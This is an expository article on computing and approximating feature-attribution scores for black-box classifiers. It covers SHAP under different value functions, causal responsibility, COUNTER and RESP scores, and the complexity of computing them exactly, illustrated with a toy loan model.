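# Approximating feature-influence scores of black-box models by sampling

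## What a feature-influence score is and what a black box allows

A feature-influence score is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one output of a predictive model. The usual example is a loan applicant who is refused by a bank's classifier and asks which item on the form mattered. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this example, with a short answer such as "the number of recent inquiries into your credit history". To give that answer, the bank has to score every feature and report the one with the highest score, or the top few.

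An explanation of this kind is local, meaning that it concerns one decision about one person. (A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. An auditor might want that, but it is a separate problem.)

Most scores in use come from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made the rule popular for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), who tested such scores on fraud analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution. A smaller family of scores based on theories of causation rates a feature by its responsibility, which is roughly how few other features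 must be changed before changing this one flips the decision.

### Queries, coalitions and a toy lender

A black-box model f takes n features and returns a number, which may be a risk score or just 0 or 1. Someone explaining the model can only submit inputs of their choice and read the outputs, without seeing its weights, gradients or code. The same method therefore works equally well for a neural network, a set of decision trees or a hand-written program. The drawback is that they can learn about f only one query at a time.

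Suppose a lender uses the model f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), which is small enough to work out by hand. Each feature is 0 or 1, and an output of 1 means refusal. Feature x1 marks many recent credit inquiries, x2 a short credit history, and x3 high card balances. The applicant has all three, so the explained input (the single input whose output needs explaining) is x = (1,1,1), and f(x) = 1.

A feature-influence score has to account for changes to groups of features, because changing one feature at a time can miss influence. Setting x1 to 0 turns the refusal into an acceptance. Setting only x2 or only x3 to 0 changes nothing, because the other still makes the OR true. One-at-a-time changes therefore give x2 and x3 no influence, even though an applicant with neither would have got the loan.

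A coalition S is a set of features that keep their values from x while the others vary. The value function v(S) is the resulting expected output of f. It equals f(x) when S contains every feature, and the mean output over the population when S is empty. Defining this expectation requires a distribution for the features outside S, so Bertossi and colleagues assume that the explainer has both a black box and a probability distribution over applicants. In the toy case, let each feature be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

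### What to put in place of a missing feature

Real applicants' features are not independent, and the several ways to fill the slots outside S give different scores. These methods also differ considerably in what they require from the person computing the scores.

The simplest method is to fill the empty slots with values from one fixed reference input x′, called a baseline. Computing v(S) then takes a single query and involves no randomness, but x′ is hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with sex among its features and a baseline of all zeros. The feature's score for a male applicant is 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

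The interventional value function replaces the single reference with a random one. It draws the missing features jointly from the population, regardless of the values in S, and averages the model's outputs. Many papers call it "marginal", after the marginal distribution of the missing features. The name "interventional" overstates what the method does because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it changes only the model's inputs, not the applicant's actual credit history.

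The conditional value function draws values for the missing features from the part of the population that agrees with x on S. If S includes age and the applicant is 22, it draws length of credit history from 22-year-olds. This avoids impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit, which interventional draws can produce. Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two is right to use.

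A product distribution draws every missing feature separately, from that feature's own frequencies. This ignores the missing features' dependence on each other as well as on S, whereas interventional draws ignore only their dependence on S. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) justifies this simplification on practical grounds, since a classifier usually comes without a model of how its inputs are distributed, and separate frequencies are easy to estimate. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the same shortcut for models that multiply one factor per feature. For these models, the shortcut multiplies the factors' averages instead of averaging their products, and the two results agree only if the missing features are independent.

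Finally, one can treat an empirical sample, such as the bank's table of past applicants, as the whole population. Bertossi and colleagues like that this keeps the correlations but dislike that it gives probability zero to every applicant not in the table. The approach can fail badly when combined with conditioning. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers an applicant in the table who shares no exact feature value with anyone else, which can easily happen when values are recorded precisely, such as incomes to the cent. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the applicant's own row. Whichever feature comes first therefore appears to explain everything, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, whatever f is.

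If the features are independent, the conditional, interventional and product value functions coincide, which is why the toy lender has only one v apart from baselines. The conditional and interventional functions can also agree when features are dependent. If x2 and x3 are always equal in the population and x1 is independent of them, for example, the two functions agree on all eight coalitions of the toy lender. Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore slightly overstate the difference in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* when they say that the two functions yield different Shapley values whenever the features are dependent. Still, the functions are guaranteed to agree for every model only if the features are independent.

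So which of these can someone sample with nothing but queries and a table of data?

- A fixed baseline needs no sampling, and no data either once somebody has chosen x′.
- For the interventional function, pick a row at random, copy its values into the slots outside S, and query f. The output is a random number whose average is v(S), provided the rows are independent draws from the population.
- The product distribution works the same way, except that each missing feature gets its value from a freshly picked row.
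- An empirical sample is already in hand. Anyone with the patience can go through every row and compute v(S) exactly, although for the conditional version the answer may rest on very few rows.
- The conditional function for the real population is the one that queries and data do not give.

In the conditional case, matching rows are hard to find. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone else in the data will have. One can accept near matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that different tolerances gave different scores, with no clear rule for choosing between them. The alternative is to fit an extra model, such as a Gaussian distribution for the features, a generative model that produces plausible missing values, or a network trained to predict f's output from partial inputs. All of these approaches introduce their own errors, which are hard to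 measure because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) finds that two current packages for estimating conditional importances still lack confidence intervals with established coverage guarantees.

This largely explains what the software does. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but, as Chen and colleagues recount, suggested using the interventional one in practice because conditional expectations were so hard to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that KernelSHAP (which works on any model) and TreeSHAP (which works on decision trees) typically compute interventional scores.

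### The Shapley value

Once v is fixed, the remaining job is to turn its 2ⁿ values into n scores. The basic quantity is the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in expected output when feature i joins S. This depends on S, so a score for feature i has to average over coalitions somehow. Shapley's way is to let the features arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is its marginal contribution to the features already present, averaged over all n! orderings:

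φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over orderings π of [ v(Bᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Bᵢ) ], where Bᵢ is the set of features before i in π.

Many orderings put the same set S in front of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! orderings share that marginal contribution. Collecting them gives the other standard form, a weighted sum over coalitions:

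φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here "at random" means that players arrive in random order, so every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, and so is every coalition of a given size. Giving every coalition the same weight instead produces a different score, the Banzhaf value. When v comes from a model and an input, the Shapley value of a feature is its SHAP score.

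The property that sets the Shapley value apart for most users is efficiency. Take any one ordering and add up the marginal contributions along it. Each term starts where the previous one ended, so everything in between cancels and the total is v(all features) − v(∅). That holds for every ordering and therefore for the average:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − mean output.

(With a fixed baseline, f(x′) replaces the mean output.) The scores therefore add up exactly to the difference between this applicant's output and the typical one. A positive score means the feature raised the output, which for the toy lender is towards refusal, and a negative score means the feature lowered it.

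Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency together with three other axioms: interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. People often cite this uniqueness as the reason for using SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the axioms concern v, not f, and that one model yields many different v's. The scores are unique only after someone has chosen how to fill the missing slots.

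### The toy lender in full

With nothing fixed, refusal requires x1 = 1 (probability 1/2) and at least one of x2 and x3 equal to 1 (probability 3/4), so v(∅) = 3/8. Fixing x1 leaves only the second condition random, so v({1}) = 3/4. Fixing x2, x3 or both satisfies the second condition and leaves only x1 random, so v({2}) = v({3}) = v({2,3}) = 1/2. Fixing x1 and at least one of the others guarantees refusal, so v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = v({1,2,3}) = 1.

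With three features there are six orderings.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Contribution of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

Each row adds up to 5/8, and so do the averages (11/24 + 2/24 + 2/24 = 15/24). This total equals f(x) minus the mean output, 1 − 3/8, as efficiency requires.

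The weighted sum gives the same result. For n = 3 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair, so the score of x1 is (1/3)(3/8) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/2) = 11/24. Equal weights of 1/4 would give the Banzhaf values 15/32, 3/32 and 3/32, which add up to 21/32 rather than 5/8.

The applicant therefore learns that the recent inquiries account for most of the unfavorable result, and that the short history and the high balances each account for a little. Those last two scored zero when features were changed one at a time. SHAP gives them nonzero scores because it also includes what x2 adds when x3 is not yet fixed.

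Now suppose the model stays the same but the population changes so that x1 and x2 always take the same value. Everybody with many recent inquiries then has a short history, and vice versa, while x3 remains an independent coin flip. Each feature on its own still equals 1 with probability 1/2, and the explained input is still (1,1,1).

| How missing features get their values | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
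| Fixed baseline (0,0,0) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Product distribution | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| Interventional | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

These scores are exact, with no sampling, yet the rows differ in which features matter. Under the conditional function, x2 has the same score as x1, because learning one reveals the other, and x3's score drops to zero. An estimate of a SHAP score therefore approximates a score from one row of this table, and it helps to know which row.

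### The vocabulary of estimation

Three features make eight coalitions. The credit dataset Bertossi and colleagues used in their experiments has 10,459 rows and 23 features, which make more than 8 million coalitions. Computing every interventional v(S) by brute force, using every row to fill in the features outside S, would take about 88 billion queries to explain one applicant, which is why researchers are interested in sampling.

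In the toy case, v(∅) = 3/8. Someone who doesn't know this value can estimate it by querying f on 100 random inputs and averaging the outputs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. The variance of an estimate is its expected squared distance from its own average. For a single query, the variance is (3/8)(5/8) = 15/64. Averaging m independent queries divides the variance by m, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) with 100 queries is about 0.05.

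An unbiased estimator can still produce individual estimates that are far off. We describe this risk with an error tolerance ε, the largest error we will accept, and a failure probability δ, the chance that the actual error is larger. In the example, an estimate from 100 queries will miss 3/8 by more than 0.05 about three times in ten, so δ is roughly 0.3 for ε = 0.05. More queries reduce δ for the same ε.

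Complexity theory addresses whether any method could avoid sampling altogether. It classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. The input here includes f itself, written out as a formula or a circuit, which gives a method more information than a black box would. If a problem is hard even with the formula, it is no easier with queries alone, because anyone who has the formula can compute the answers to those queries.

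P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes/no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether any applicant gets refused is such a problem, because a single refused applicant proves the "yes". #P consists of the corresponding counting problems, such as how many of the possible applicants get refused, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in #P. The toy lender refuses 3 of the 8 possible applicants, so v(∅) = 3/8. The mean output of a 0/1 model under equal probabilities is always a count like this divided by 2ⁿ, so computing v(∅), the first value that a SHAP score needs, requires solving a hard counting problem.

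The remaining two classes, BPP and RP, allow an algorithm to flip coins. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) defines BPP as the problems for which some polynomial-time randomized algorithm outputs "yes" with probability at least 3/4 when the answer is yes, and at most 1/4 when it is no. RP is stricter, because the algorithm must never output "yes" when the answer is no. Running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer (for RP, one "yes" is enough) makes the chance of error as small as one likes. Every problem in P is in RP, and every problem in RP is in both NP and BPP. Most researchers believe that BPP does not contain all of NP, though nobody has proved it. If a fast sampling method for some score would put all of NP inside BPP, they take that as strong evidence that no such method exists.

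## Causal scores: counterfactual causes and responsibility

SHAP credits x2 in the toy lender by averaging over coalitions, even though changing x2 alone does not undo the refusal. Theories of causation also credit x2, but on the grounds that changing it would undo the refusal in a nearby situation. The score then depends on how many other features have to change to reach that situation.

### Contingencies and responsibility

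A counterfactual cause is a feature paired with a new value that flips the outcome when no other feature changes. For the applicant (1,1,1), only changing x1 to 0 qualifies.

An actual cause may change the decision only when other features change too. These other features form the contingency set Γ, and w denotes their new values. In the definition that Bertossi and colleagues use, a change to feature i is an actual cause with contingency (Γ, w) if setting Γ to w leaves the refusal in place and then changing feature i as well turns it into an acceptance. In their example, a 30-year-old applicant would still be refused with no recent credit inquiries, but would get the loan if she had no inquiries and were also 35. The inquiries are then an actual cause, with age as the contingency.

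For x2 in the toy lender, the search runs as follows.

- With no contingency, changing x2 gives (1,0,1), which the lender still refuses.
- With x1 as the contingency, setting x1 to 0 gives (0,1,1), which the lender already accepts. This breaks the first condition, so x1 cannot serve.
- With x3 as the contingency, setting x3 to 0 gives (1,1,0), which the lender refuses. Changing x2 as well gives (1,0,0), which it accepts.

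So x2 is an actual cause with contingency set {x3}, and by symmetry x3 is one with contingency set {x2}. The definition needs the first condition to exclude irrelevant features. Suppose the form also had a feature x4 that the lender ignores. Changing x1 and x4 together flips the outcome, so without that condition x4 would count as a cause of the refusal.

Chockler and Halpern quantified this in 2004. A feature's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set, or 0 if no such set exists. In the toy lender, x1 has responsibility 1, and x2 and x3 each have 1/2.

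Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, instead looks for sets of changes that flip the outcome and contain no smaller set that also flips it. He gives each feature a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set it belongs to. The toy lender has two of these sets, {x1} and {x2, x3}, so the scores are the same. An applicant may find the sets more useful than the scores, since each set amounts to advice, such as holding fewer credit cards, and an explainer can exclude useless advice, such as becoming younger. The scores can be hard to compute, though. For some polynomial-time classifiers, deciding whether a feature's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete.

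### Averaging over a feature's values: COUNTER and RESP

Responsibility works well when every feature is 0 or 1, but it can mislead when features have more values. Bertossi and colleagues illustrate this with a US bank that has refused an applicant a loan. Among millions of past customers, a clerk finds one who got the loan and differed from the applicant only in being born in Luxembourg. Place of birth is therefore a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1, the highest possible. But it is a poor explanation, because almost everyone else who matched the applicant on all features except place of birth was also refused.

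Their remedy is to average over the values the feature could take. The COUNTER score of feature i is

COUNTER(i) = f(x) − E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i ],

where X is a random applicant. For a refusal by a 0/1 model, this is the probability that redrawing feature i, with everything else fixed, produces an acceptance. Suppose that one person in 10,000 comes from Luxembourg, that birthplace is independent of the other features, and that the bank refuses this applicant for every other birthplace. Place of birth then has a COUNTER score of 0.0001.

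The RESP score adds contingencies. Let z be the input x with the features in Γ set to w, chosen so that f(z) = f(x). Then

RESP(i; Γ, w) = ( f(z) − E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = zⱼ for every j ≠ i ] ) / (1 + |Γ|).

Computing RESP(i) starts with Γ empty, where the formula reduces to COUNTER. If the result is zero, the next step is to try contingency sets of size 1, then 2, and so on, until a size gives a nonzero result. Several sets and values may give nonzero scores at that size. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) takes the largest of these scores.

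In the toy lender with fair coins, redrawing x1 gives 0 half the time, so COUNTER and RESP are both 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For x2, COUNTER is 1 − 1 = 0, so the RESP calculation next tries Γ = {x3} with x3 set to 0. From (1,1,0), redrawing x2 produces an acceptance half the time, and dividing the resulting difference of 1/2 by 1 + 1 gives a RESP of 1/4.

| Feature | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility | COUNTER | RESP | SHAP |
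|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | none needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/24 |
| x2 | {x3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| x3 | {x2} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

RESP equals responsibility divided by 2 here only because each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x1 equals 0 for only 10% of applicants while x2 and x3 equal 0 for 90%, the RESP score of x1 drops to 0.1 and those of x2 and x3 rise to 0.45. The responsibilities are still 1, 1/2 and 1/2. RESP depends on how common the alternative values are as well as on how many changes are needed, so it can rank features in the opposite order from responsibility.

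The stopping rule also means that weakening the evidence against a feature can raise its score. Place of birth keeps its score of 0.0001 even if, after one contingent change, half the population's birthplaces would have led to an acceptance. If the bank had also refused the Luxembourger, COUNTER would be zero, the search would continue, and the score would rise to (1/2)/2 = 1/4.

### How RESP relates to SHAP

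Bertossi and colleagues prove one exact link between the two families. When v is the conditional value function, the term of the SHAP sum with the largest coalition S equals the COUNTER score divided by n. In this term, S contains every feature except i. The term's weight is (n−1)!·0!/n! = 1/n, and its marginal contribution is v(all features) − v(all but i), which is the COUNTER score by definition.

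In the toy lender example, this links the scores only weakly. For x1, the top level contributes (1/2)/3 = 1/6 = 4/24 to a SHAP score of 11/24. For x2 it contributes nothing, so the whole SHAP score of 1/12 comes from smaller coalitions, half from the empty one and half from those with a single member. The influence of x2 appears in SHAP because x3 varies at random, and in RESP because x3 is set to 0.

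The two scores can also differ in sign. Bertossi and colleagues saw negative SHAP scores in their experiments, and the toy lender gives one too. It refuses applicant (1,1,0) despite low card balances. The SHAP score of x3 is (1/3)(−1/8) + (1/6)(−1/4) = −1/12, because low balances make refusal less likely when x2 is not yet fixed. The RESP score of x3 is 0, because raising the balances never turns a refusal into an acceptance. When a 0/1 model outputs 1, RESP cannot be negative, because it subtracts an average of at most 1 from f(z) = 1. A refused applicant therefore cannot use RESP to find out what counted in their favor.

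Unlike SHAP scores, RESP scores need not add up to a particular total. In the toy lender they happen to total 1. Suppose instead that a lender checks for ten warning signs, each present independently with probability 1/2, and refuses only applicants who have all ten. For an applicant with all ten, every feature has a RESP score of 1/2, and the total is 5. If one sign is enough for refusal, every feature of the same applicant needs the other nine as its contingency set and scores (1/2)/10, for a total of 1/2. A RESP score is therefore not a share of the outcome, and reporting it as a percentage would be a mistake.

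### Why a table of past applicants is not enough

Both COUNTER and RESP condition on the values of all the features but one, and a dataset may contain few or no records that match those values. In the population in which x1 and x2 always agree, nobody has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so redrawing x1 for an applicant with x2 = 1 always returns 1. The COUNTER score of x1 is therefore zero, even though submitting (0,1,1) to the model would change the refusal to an acceptance.

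If the explainer treats a table of past applicants as the whole population, nearly every applicant has this problem. For RESP to be nonzero with an empty contingency set, the table must contain a row that matches the applicant on every feature except one. With a contingency set of size c, it must contain a row that matches on all but c + 1 features. Bertossi and colleagues bound the chance of finding one. Let the table have N rows, let feature j have dⱼ possible values, and pick an applicant at random. The probability that any feature has a nonzero RESP score with a contingency set of size at most c is no more than

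N · (1 + d₁ + … + dₙ)^(c+1) / (d₁ · d₂ · … · dₙ).

The proof uses a union bound. It adds up the chances that the applicant matches a given row on every feature outside a given set of c + 1 features, over all rows and all such sets.

With 30 features of 10 values each and 10,000 rows, there are 10³⁰ possible applicants. The bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ for an empty contingency set and about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for c = 8. The paper prints 2 × 10⁻⁵ for c = 8, but its formula gives ten times that. The bound is also loose, since counting the sets of nine features exactly, instead of using the power in the formula, lowers the figure for c = 8 to roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. An explanation of the form "your income mattered, given eight other changes to your application" would also not help anyone much.

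The proof assumes that the applicant is drawn uniformly from all 10³⁰ combinations, which is somewhat questionable because real applicants resemble each other. A real applicant is therefore more likely to have a near match in the table. How much more likely depends on the data and can't be determined from the theorem.

Bertossi and colleagues compute RESP under the product distribution, where COUNTER needs only one query for each value of the feature. They compute SHAP under the empirical distribution, because computing it exactly under the product distribution is intractable. Their comparison of the two scores on credit data therefore uses a different distribution for each score.

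### The Old Boys' Club Bank

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, test causal scores on an invented bank. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and refuses everyone else outright. It refuses Alice, who has bad credit. The intuitive reason is her gender, since the bank never checked her credit.

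The but-for test counts a feature as a cause, also called a counterfactual cause, if changing that feature alone would have changed the outcome. Neither gender nor credit passes this test in Alice's case. She would still have failed the credit check if she were a man, and her gender would still have led to the same outcome if she had good credit. Extending the test to sets of features makes gender and credit together a cause, but doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

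Contingency sets do not separate gender from credit either. As far as an observer can tell, the bank refuses anyone who is a woman or has bad credit, an OR of the same form as the one joining x2 and x3 in the toy lender. Each feature is the other's contingency, so each gets responsibility 1/2. If the features are independent and their two values are equally likely, RESP gives each feature 1/4 and SHAP gives each 1/8.

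Halpern's later version of the definition of actual causality, which Urbaniak and colleagues adopt, can break the tie. It lets the explainer hold other variables, called witnesses, fixed only at the values they actually had. Witnesses include steps inside the bank's procedure. One step records whether the applicant failed a credit check, and Alice's record is "no" because she never had one. If the explainer holds that record fixed and changes her gender, the bank grants the loan. If the explainer changes her credit instead, the bank refuses her whatever else stays fixed. Gender is therefore an actual cause and credit is not.

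One possible objection is that this argument relies on an impossible applicant, a man with bad credit who did not fail the check that the bank gives every man. Urbaniak and colleagues answer that the verdict also rests on tracing the procedure on Alice's own application. This shows that bad credit can affect the decision only through a failed check, and Alice did not fail one.

The more serious difficulty for anyone limited to queries is that the witness is not an input. Suppose a rival bank checks everybody's credit, refuses those who fail, and then refuses any remaining women. Like the first bank, it refuses exactly the applicants who are women or have bad credit, so every query gets the same answer at both banks. But the rival bank refuses Alice at the credit check, without considering her gender, so the same definition now names credit as the cause. No score that depends only on queries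 and a distribution over inputs can give the right answer for both banks.

### Necessity, sufficiency and what SHAP claims

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed probabilities that grade the but-for test. Let C be a possible cause with actual value c and alternative c′, let Y be the outcome with actual value y, and write Y[C := c] for the outcome after someone sets C to c. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened:

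PN = P( Y[C := c′] ≠ y | C = c, Y = y ).

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither was present:

PS = P( Y[C := c] = y | C = c′, Y ≠ y ).

In the toy lender, every refused applicant with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, and half of them have x3 = 0. Changing x2 to 0 would get only that half accepted, so the PN of x2 = 1 is 1/2. Accepted applicants with x2 = 0 come in three equally likely kinds, and only those with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 would be refused if x2 became 1, so its PS is 1/3. For x1 = 1, PN is 1 and PS is 3/4. These scores are averages over a population. Conditioning on the other features of a particular applicant gives a score for that applicant. For (1,1,1), the PN of x2 is 0, which agrees with the but-for test.

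Urbaniak and colleagues apply these probabilities to a version of the bank that does not follow its policy strictly. It checks 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses everyone it does not check. It still lends to 5% of the men who fail the check and refuses 10% of the women who pass it. The chances of approval are then as follows.

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0.18 |
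| Man | 0.045 | 0.9 |

For Alice personally, PN is 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit, and PS is 1 for both. SHAP scores for the refusal, with each feature an independent fair coin, are 0.107 for gender and 0.174 for credit. Both methods thus put credit first, although there is an 80% chance that the bank never checked it. (Probabilistic causal impact, the score that Urbaniak and colleagues propose, averages over witnesses and puts gender first.)

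Credit ranks first because it moves the approval rates in the table more than gender does. SHAP's reliance on correlation, which they blame, cannot be the reason here, because gender and credit are independent and the conditional and interventional scores coincide. Their complaint that gender gets the same SHAP score for Alice as for Bob, a man with bad credit, holds only if one ignores the sign. The scores are 0.107 and −0.107, and the signs correctly show that gender counted against Alice and in favor of Bob.

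Adding the failed-check record as a third feature does not fix the problem with SHAP. Urbaniak and colleagues try this with Causal SHAP, a variant that sets the features in S and then draws the missing features from a causal model. Alice's credit still scores higher than her gender, 0.176 to 0.097. Bob's scores are undefined because some coalitions combine good credit with a failed check. No such applicant can exist, so the model has no output for these coalitions.

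One defense of SHAP is that it was never meant to measure causation. It divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features, and Bertossi and colleagues themselves say that it has no causal semantics. Urbaniak and colleagues partly concede this. In another of their examples, a signal affects an outcome through an intermediate variable, and every variable is at its average. All the SHAP scores are zero, even though the outcome still depends on the signal. They accept these scores as correct because the prediction equals its mean.

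The defense succeeds against the charge that SHAP got Alice's case wrong. Her scores even suit the practical question of which change would help her more, since better credit would raise her chance of a loan to 18% and being a man only to 4.5%. But if a bank sent her the same scores as its reasons for refusing her, it would be telling her that her credit mattered most, when it had probably never looked at her credit.

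## Why exact scores are intractable

Computing exact SHAP scores with only query access to the model takes exponentially many queries. Having the model's formula removes the need for queries, but for many kinds of model there is still no fast way to compute the scores from it.

### The cost in queries

The Shapley value of feature i depends on the value v(T) of every coalition T. The sum includes v(T) as the value after i joins if T contains i, and as the value before i joins if it doesn't. The Shapley weights are never zero, so changing v(T) for a single T always changes the score.

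Suppose the missing features come from a fixed baseline that differs from x in every feature. Each coalition T then corresponds to a different input, and finding v(T) takes one query. After queries for all but one coalition, two models could match on every output so far and differ on the last input. Their scores would then differ, so any score computed from those queries would be wrong for at least one of them, whichever coalition was left out. Without prior knowledge of f, an exact score therefore takes all 2ⁿ queries.

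Computing exact scores for 20 features requires 1,048,576 queries, or about 17 minutes at a thousand queries per second. For 50 features, it requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ queries, which would take more than 35,000 years at the same rate.

Exact scores remain intractable when a population replaces the baseline. If the features are fair coin flips, as in the toy lender, the score of feature i is a weighted sum of the outputs at all 2ⁿ inputs. Every weight is nonzero, positive if the input has the same value of feature i as x and negative otherwise.

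### Hard even when the model is known

Efficiency turns any method for computing SHAP scores into a method for counting. For a 0/1 model whose features are fair coins, the scores add up to f(x) minus a mean output that is just a count divided by 2ⁿ. Rearranging gives an identity that Arenas and colleagues prove for every such model:

number of inputs with output 1 = 2ⁿ · ( f(x) − (φ₁ + … + φₙ) ).

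In the toy lender, the scores of applicant (1,1,1) add up to 5/8, so the identity gives 8 · (1 − 5/8) = 3, which is the number of possible applicants the lender refuses. Any other applicant gives the same count. For example, the scores of (0,0,0), whom the lender accepts, add up to −3/8, and 8 · (0 + 3/8) = 3.

A fast method for computing SHAP scores would therefore also give a fast method for counting, because one could add up the n scores and solve for the count. Computing the scores must then be hard whenever counting is hard.

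Bertossi and colleagues apply this to monotone 2CNF formulas. Such a formula lists pairs of features and outputs 1 if every pair has at least one feature equal to 1. (The toy lender is one, with x2 and x3 as one pair and x1 paired with itself.) Counting the inputs with output 1 is #P-complete, meaning that the problem is in #P and is as hard as any problem in that class. This is true even though setting every feature to 1 always gives output 1, and raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output.

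The reduction needs a table of only two past applicants, one with all zeros and one with all ones. Each feature equals 1 in half the rows, so the product distribution built from this table makes each feature 0 or 1 with equal probability. The applicant to explain is the one with all ones, for whom f(x) = 1. One minus the sum of this applicant's feature scores is the mean output, and multiplying that by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Anyone who could compute SHAP scores quickly for monotone 2CNF formulas, even with access to the whole formula, could therefore solve every problem in #P quickly, and every problem in NP as well.

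### Scores are as hard as averages

The counting argument shows that SHAP scores are at least as hard to compute as the mean output of f. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that under product distributions the scores are also no harder, up to polynomial factors, because a method that computes the mean exactly for every product distribution can be used to compute them. This is somewhat surprising, since the sum for each score runs over exponentially many coalitions.

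The proof groups coalitions by size. In the toy lender, the output is g = x2 OR x3 if x1 = 1, and 0 if x1 = 0. The score of x1 therefore depends on the expected value of g when each subset of x2 and x3 keeps the applicant's values. Let aₖ be the sum of these expected values over all coalitions of k features from x2 and x3.

Now pick a number z > 0. Let each of x2 and x3 keep the applicant's value with probability z/(1+z), and otherwise draw it as usual. This is just another product distribution, in which each feature equals 1 with probability (1/2 + z)/(1 + z). The chance that exactly the members of a given coalition of size k keep their values is zᵏ/(1+z)². Multiplying the mean of g under this distribution by (1+z)² therefore gives

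a₀ + a₁z + a₂z².

For z = 1, 2 and 3, the means of g are 15/16, 35/36 and 63/64, and the products are 15/4, 35/4 and 63/4. Solving these three equations gives a₀ = 3/4, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. When x1 is missing, it equals 0 half the time, so its marginal contributions are half of a₀, a₁ and a₂. With Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the score is (1/2)(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 11/24, the same as before.

With n features, the method needs a number of exact averages proportional to n, plus time of order n³ to solve the equations. Estimating the averages by sampling would be a poor way to approximate the scores, because equations of this form can magnify small errors enormously as n grows.

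### Models with fast exact scores

Under a product distribution, a type of model has tractable SHAP scores if its mean output is tractable. For linear regression, the mean output is the output at the mean input, and a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value in x and its mean.

Decision trees are almost as easy. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the mean output is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. Written as a tree, the toy lender checks x1, then x2, and then x3 if the first two don't determine the output. Its two refusal leaves have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 3/8. If an ensemble sums the outputs of many trees, its scores are the sums of the trees' scores.

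Van den Broeck and colleagues also list, as easy cases, formulas whose clauses overlap only in a limited way. For example, take a formula over a row of 50 features that outputs 1 when every pair of neighbors includes a 1. We can count the inputs with output 1 in a single pass along the row by keeping separate counts of the combinations that end in 0 and in 1, and the total is 32,951,280,099. This count is easy even though the formula is a monotone 2CNF, a class that is hard in general.

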